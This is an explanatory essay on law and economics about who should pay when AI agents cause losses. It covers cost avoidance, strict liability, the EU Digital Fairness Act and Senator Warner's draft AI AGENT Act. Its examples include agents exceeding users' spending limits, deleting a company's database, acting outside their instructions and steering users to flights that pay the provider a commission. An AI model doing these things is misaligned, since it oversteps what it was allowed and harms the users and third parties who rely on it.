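A seller can sometimes prevent a mistake just as cheaply. If a regular customer orders ten times the usual amount, a ten-minute phone call might cost the seller $5 of a clerk's time. The seller has no usual amount to compare with a new customer's order, and calling every new customer would waste money.

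### Insurance or a fund that shares the loss

Many countries require drivers to carry liability insurance so that an injured person isn't left unpaid because the driver has no money. A similar rule for providers would protect customers if a small provider went bankrupt. An industry-funded scheme could instead compensate victims without anyone having to prove who was at fault. Both would be especially useful to people who have no contract with the provider and no way to choose a safer one.

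A fund can also weaken providers' incentive to prevent losses. Suppose ten providers pay equal shares into a fund. If one of them spends $500,000 on a repair that prevents $1.35 million of losses, its own contribution falls by only $135,000, so it loses money on the repair. Charging each provider according to its record of losses would solve this problem, but insurers don't yet have enough claims data to set such prices with much confidence.

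### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

Economists who study law have a standard way to choose between these answers. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. Prevention is worthwhile only if it costs less than the loss.

Suppose a fault in how an agent handles quantities will cause 200 losses of $6,750 each, or $1.35 million in total. The provider can fix the fault for $500,000. A million users can catch the same mistakes by each spending an hour checking orders, which costs $20 million if their time is worth $20 an hour.

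| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Losses prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $1.35 million of losses |
| Provider repairs the fault | $500,000 | $1.35 million | $850,000 saved |
| Every user checks for an hour | $20 million | $1.35 million | $18.65 million wasted |

The provider can clearly avoid the loss most cheaply. Each user's share of the expected loss is only $1.35, which pays for about four minutes of checking, so it is sensible for a user to skip the hour of checking. If the law leaves the loss with users, they still won't check, and the provider has little reason to make the repair.

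The usual liability cap doesn't change this. With a limit of $240 per customer, the provider owes at most $48,000 for 200 losses, far less than the repair costs. If all 200 customers also cancelled, the provider would lose another $48,000 a year in fees.

In theory, the market could solve the problem without any change in the law. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining is free, the parties will reach the efficient result whichever of them the law makes liable. The repair costs 50 cents per user, and users would pay that to avoid an expected loss of $1.35. But they can't see which provider has made the repair, so a provider that raises its price by 50 cents may lose customers. Publishing failure rates would help, and might make a new liability rule less necessary.

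### When careless instructions cause the losses

Now suppose the agent works properly, but users cause the same 200 losses by giving it careless instructions. One user writes "reorder the usual" just after an unusually large order, and another types 500 instead of 50. A million users could avoid nearly all of these mistakes if each spent one minute a year stating quantities clearly. At $20 an hour, their time would cost about $333,000 in total.

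The provider can't prevent these mistakes with better software alone, because it doesn't know what each user meant. Suppose it has to employ people to query 100,000 unusual orders at $30 each, which would cost $3 million. Users could then prevent the mistakes at the lowest cost. If the law made the provider liable, the provider would rather pay $1.35 million in compensation than spend $3 million on queries. Users would have less reason to take the extra minute, so the number of mistakes might rise.

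Most real losses will fall between these two cases. For example, an instruction may be slightly ambiguous, but a well-designed agent would have asked about it. A court or regulator could reduce the user's compensation according to how careless the instruction was, as many courts do when a victim's own negligence contributes to an accident. This gives both the user and the provider some reason to be careful, but it makes each case more expensive to settle. For a loss of $6,750, a simpler rule may work better, such as making the provider pay when its logs show that the agent departed from a number the user stated clearly.

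### When the seller gains part of what the firm loses

The calculation so far includes everything the firm lost, but some of that money may be the seller's gain. If each part costs $30 to make, only $2,250 of the $6,750 is a real loss. Two hundred such orders would then destroy $450,000 of value, which is less than the $500,000 cost of the repair.

| Seller's cost to make each part | Real loss from 200 orders | Effect of the $500,000 repair on everyone together |
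|---|---|---|
| $25 | $0 | $500,000 worse off |
| $30 | $450,000 | $50,000 worse off |
| $40 | $1.35 million | $850,000 better off |

A provider that owes the full $6,750 for each mistake will make the repair in every row, because the repair saves it $850,000. In the first two rows it spends too much. This overspending is the economic argument for making the provider pay less than the victim's full loss.

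The result depends heavily on costs that are easy to overlook. If each firm also spends $300 on staff time to sell its surplus parts, the real loss in the middle row rises to $510,000 and the repair becomes worthwhile. A law can hardly set a different level of compensation for each seller based on its production costs, and courts would struggle to determine those costs.

It may be easier to undo the transfer. Suppose the law let the firm return the 450 surplus parts if it covered the seller's actual loss. The seller would refund $18,000 minus the $2,250 it would lose by reselling them. The firm's loss would fall from $6,750 to $2,250, and the law could make the provider liable for that smaller amount without giving it a reason to overspend on prevention. Sellers would object that they could no longer rely on a completed sale, and they might turn down other orders while the firm decides. A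 short deadline for returns would reduce that problem.

### The argument over strict liability

To put the loss on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, someone has to work out who that is, and the evidence can cost more than the loss. Strict liability avoids part of this work by making a company pay without proof that it was careless. The lawyers IMDA convened in Singapore disagreed about whether strict liability suits AI agents.

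Some in the group saw a precedent in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. The English courts made the reservoir's owner pay even though he had not been negligent, because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. An agent that acts outside its instructions is somewhat like the escaped water. Others were reluctant to treat AI agents as dangerous things, and a program that orders too many parts is very different from a flood.

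The group considered letting a victim claim from any of several companies, such as the model developer, the provider or the deployer. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves, perhaps according to how much control each had. The law could also name one company to pay first, based on its finances or its closeness to the victim. This would help a consumer or a stranger more clearly than the firm with 500 parts, which is itself a deployer and might have to pay.

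Supporters argued that victims would no longer have to trace a fault through training data, software and prompts, because that job would fall to the companies best able to do it. Clearer rules might make people more willing to use agents, and companies that expect to pay have a reason to limit what their agents do and add better safeguards.

Opponents worried that companies would face unlimited liability and might stay out of some markets as a result. A reservoir can flood only a limited area, but a general-purpose agent can cause losses in places its maker knows nothing about. This concern is weaker when the loss can't exceed the balance of the user's own account than when the agent can harm strangers.

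Another objection is that users would become careless if someone else paid, for example by giving vague instructions. Making users bear the first $250 of each loss, or reducing compensation when their instructions were careless, would answer much of this objection. Either rule would do less about users who hand agents more risky work because the provider bears most of the cost.

A third objection was that strict liability treats a company that tests its agents thoroughly the same as one that doesn't. Both would pay the same compensation for a given loss, but the careful company should cause fewer losses. If thorough testing cuts failures from 200 to 20, it cuts compensation from $1.35 million to $135,000. The objection is stronger for rare losses, because an unlucky one can bankrupt a careful company before its better record saves it any money. Some members of the group replied that careful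 companies should pay anyway, because they released their agents knowing that agents behave unpredictably.

### Caps, high-risk uses and consumer-only rules

Under the group's compromise options, a law could limit strict liability by capping damages or by excluding victims whom the agent harmed only indirectly. For example, it might cover PocketOS, whose database an agent deleted, but not the rental companies that lost bookings as a result. Strict liability could also apply only to high-risk uses, or only when a business supplies an agent to a consumer. As an alternative, the group discussed changing the burden of proof, so that a company would have to show that it wasn't at fault.

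The table shows how these options would apply to the firm's order for 500 parts and to a consumer whose agent ignored a $400 limit and booked a $900 flight. It assumes that the provider is the liable company and that the consumer used the flight and is $500 worse off.

| Rule | Firm's $6,750 loss | Consumer's $500 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability up to $5,000 | Provider pays $5,000 and firm $1,750 | Provider pays all of it |
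| Strict liability for high-risk uses | Firm pays, unless purchasing counts as high-risk | Consumer pays, unless travel booking counts |
| Strict liability to consumers only | Firm pays | Provider pays all of it |
| Provider must disprove fault | Provider pays unless it shows reasonable care | Same |

A cap seems the most useful of these for purely financial losses, because it can preserve the provider's reason to fix faults without exposing it to unlimited claims. In the example of the $500,000 repair, the provider breaks even at a cap of $2,500 for each of the 200 losses, so any higher cap gives it a reason to make the repair. If only half the victims claim, the cap has to exceed $5,000 to have the same effect. A cap tied to twelve months' fees is far below either figure.

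Lists of high-risk uses fit financial loss poorly, because lawmakers usually think of risk as a threat to health, safety and basic rights. Ordering parts would probably not be listed, although a mistaken order can bankrupt a small business. A rule that covers only consumers is easier to apply and protects the people with the least bargaining power, but it leaves out small firms, which often accept the same terms as consumers.

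The group's hardest question is who should pay when everyone took reasonable care and the agent still did something nobody expected, and none of these options fully answers it. IMDA suggests looking at how open each party was about the risks, who benefited from the agent and whether it was reasonable to rely on it. A provider that collects $240 a year gains much less from the agent than a firm that saves thousands of dollars in staff time, which is a reason to leave more of the loss with the firm. But if the provider advertised that nobody needs to check the orders, the firm has a good argument that it was reasonable to rely on the agent.

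### Whether agents need special rules at all

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses economics to argue against a new body of law for AI. He sees AI as largely similar to traditional products and thinks courts can handle most of its problems by adjusting existing tort law. For example, patients suing their doctors have long had trouble proving that a treatment caused their harm, because they might not have recovered anyway. Courts found ways to handle that uncertainty, and Herbosch would apply the same methods to AI.

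He does identify some real differences. AI systems can be unusually complex and opaque, and more of their benefits may go to people other than those who build or run them. The difference in who benefits matters for strict liability. Suppose an agent saves its users $10 million a year, causes $3 million of losses and earns its provider a profit of $2 million before compensation. Users and provider together are better off with the agent. But a provider that must pay the full $3 million will withdraw the agent unless it can capture enough of the savings by raising its price.

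Herbosch also separates people who choose to rely on an agent, such as a driver who decides to use an autonomous car, from people who have no say in it, such as a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using AI. The distinction fits the Singapore dispute well. A purchasing firm can set limits and choose another agent, so there is a much stronger case for leaving part of the loss with the firm than with a stranger whose booking disappears.

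One of Herbosch's suggested changes would bring American law closer to strict liability by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a maker can be liable however careful it was. The firm with 500 parts could then argue that poor training data made the agent misread quantities. But in most states it would still face the rule against recovering purely financial loss caused by a product that fails to work as expected. His approach will shift few financial losses to makers unless courts also relax that rule. Herbosch himself complains that the debate focuses too much on cars and medicine, where the harm is physical, although such cases are only a small part of what AI does.

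### The EU's Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which contains the first EU rules specifically for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. The act would replace the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It also covers manipulative website design, influencers and addictive apps.

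Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can make decisions and take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. The definition doesn't depend on whether the software counts as AI. The law firm Bristows thinks it could include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules, according to Dolejš's Czech trade press article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The rules still cover a system if the user approves every purchase.

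Under Article 26, a business that offers such a system to consumers must ask them to choose one of three settings when they first use it:

- the consumer confirms every contract
- the consumer confirms only some contracts, according to criteria such as a maximum price
- the agent makes contracts without asking

The consumer can change the setting at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must give the main details, including the price and the seller's identity. Legal 500 notes that the proposal's preamble preserves consumers' rights even when the agent acts entirely alone. When both sides use automated systems, Article 27 reduces the information the seller must provide.

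Under the strictest rule, Article 26(4)(b), an agent whose provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. An agent funded by subscriptions can therefore buy without asking, while one funded by commissions needs confirmation each time. Christoph Busch, a German law professor whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, says the disclosure duty is meant to keep agents from becoming "double agents".

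A confirmation that takes one minute costs a person whose time is worth $20 an hour about 33 cents. The rule is worthwhile if agents on commission would otherwise cost their users more than that on an average purchase, and if people read what they confirm. A commission on a €900 flight could easily earn the provider more than 33 cents, so the case for the rule is strong for large purchases and weaker for a €4 grocery item.

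The proposal mainly adds duties and shifts a loss only when someone breaches one of them. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 5(4)(c) makes any breach of the new rules an unfair commercial practice in itself. This lets consumers use the remedies for such practices, which EU law already requires to include compensation. Under Article 35(6), the Commission could also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but a fine does not compensate the consumer.

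If a European user sets an agent to ask before spending more than €400 and it books a €900 flight without asking, the provider has probably broken Article 26 and may owe the user €500. If the user had chosen the setting with no confirmations and only mentioned the €400 limit in a message, the user would probably still bear the loss, unless the provider had an undisclosed conflict of interest. The firm with 500 parts gets nothing because it isn't a consumer. Someone whose agent buys the wrong shares doesn't benefit either, because Article 26 excludes financial services.

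Writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the wider proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users. Article 26 is open to that complaint because a consumer has to choose a setting on first use, before knowing how often the agent makes mistakes, and a provider could later cite that choice as evidence that the consumer accepted the risk. The Commission estimates that the measures as a whole could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time, but that figure covers far more than agents.

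*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when they use AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, so the rules may change considerably. They would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force (Article 40).

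### Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act

US Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act relies on fiduciary-style duties, like those that require a trustee or lawyer to put another person's interests ahead of their own. An AI agent can't owe a duty, so a company has to owe it. The duty would also have to override contract terms like the clause in OpenAI's business agreement that denies any fiduciary relationship.

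A duty of loyalty addresses the same problem as Article 26(4)(b). If a shopping agent steers its user to a more expensive flight because the airline paid its provider $30, the provider has put its own interests first. A traditional fiduciary would normally have to hand over the $30 and might also have to compensate the client. But a duty of loyalty alone would leave the firm whose agent ordered 500 parts with its $6,750 loss, because that was an honest mistake that earned the provider nothing extra.

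A duty of care would cover more of these mistakes, though the firm would still have to prove carelessness. American courts are often more willing to hold fiduciaries liable for purely financial losses than manufacturers, because a fiduciary's duty exists independently of any contract. A fiduciary-style law could therefore allow claims that the economic loss rule now bars for most customers.

Fiduciary-style duties by themselves only set rules for how a provider should behave. They shift a user's loss to the provider if users can sue for damages and the provider's terms can't remove that right. Otherwise, users might recover no more than the fees they paid, like clients who sue under the Investment Advisers Act.
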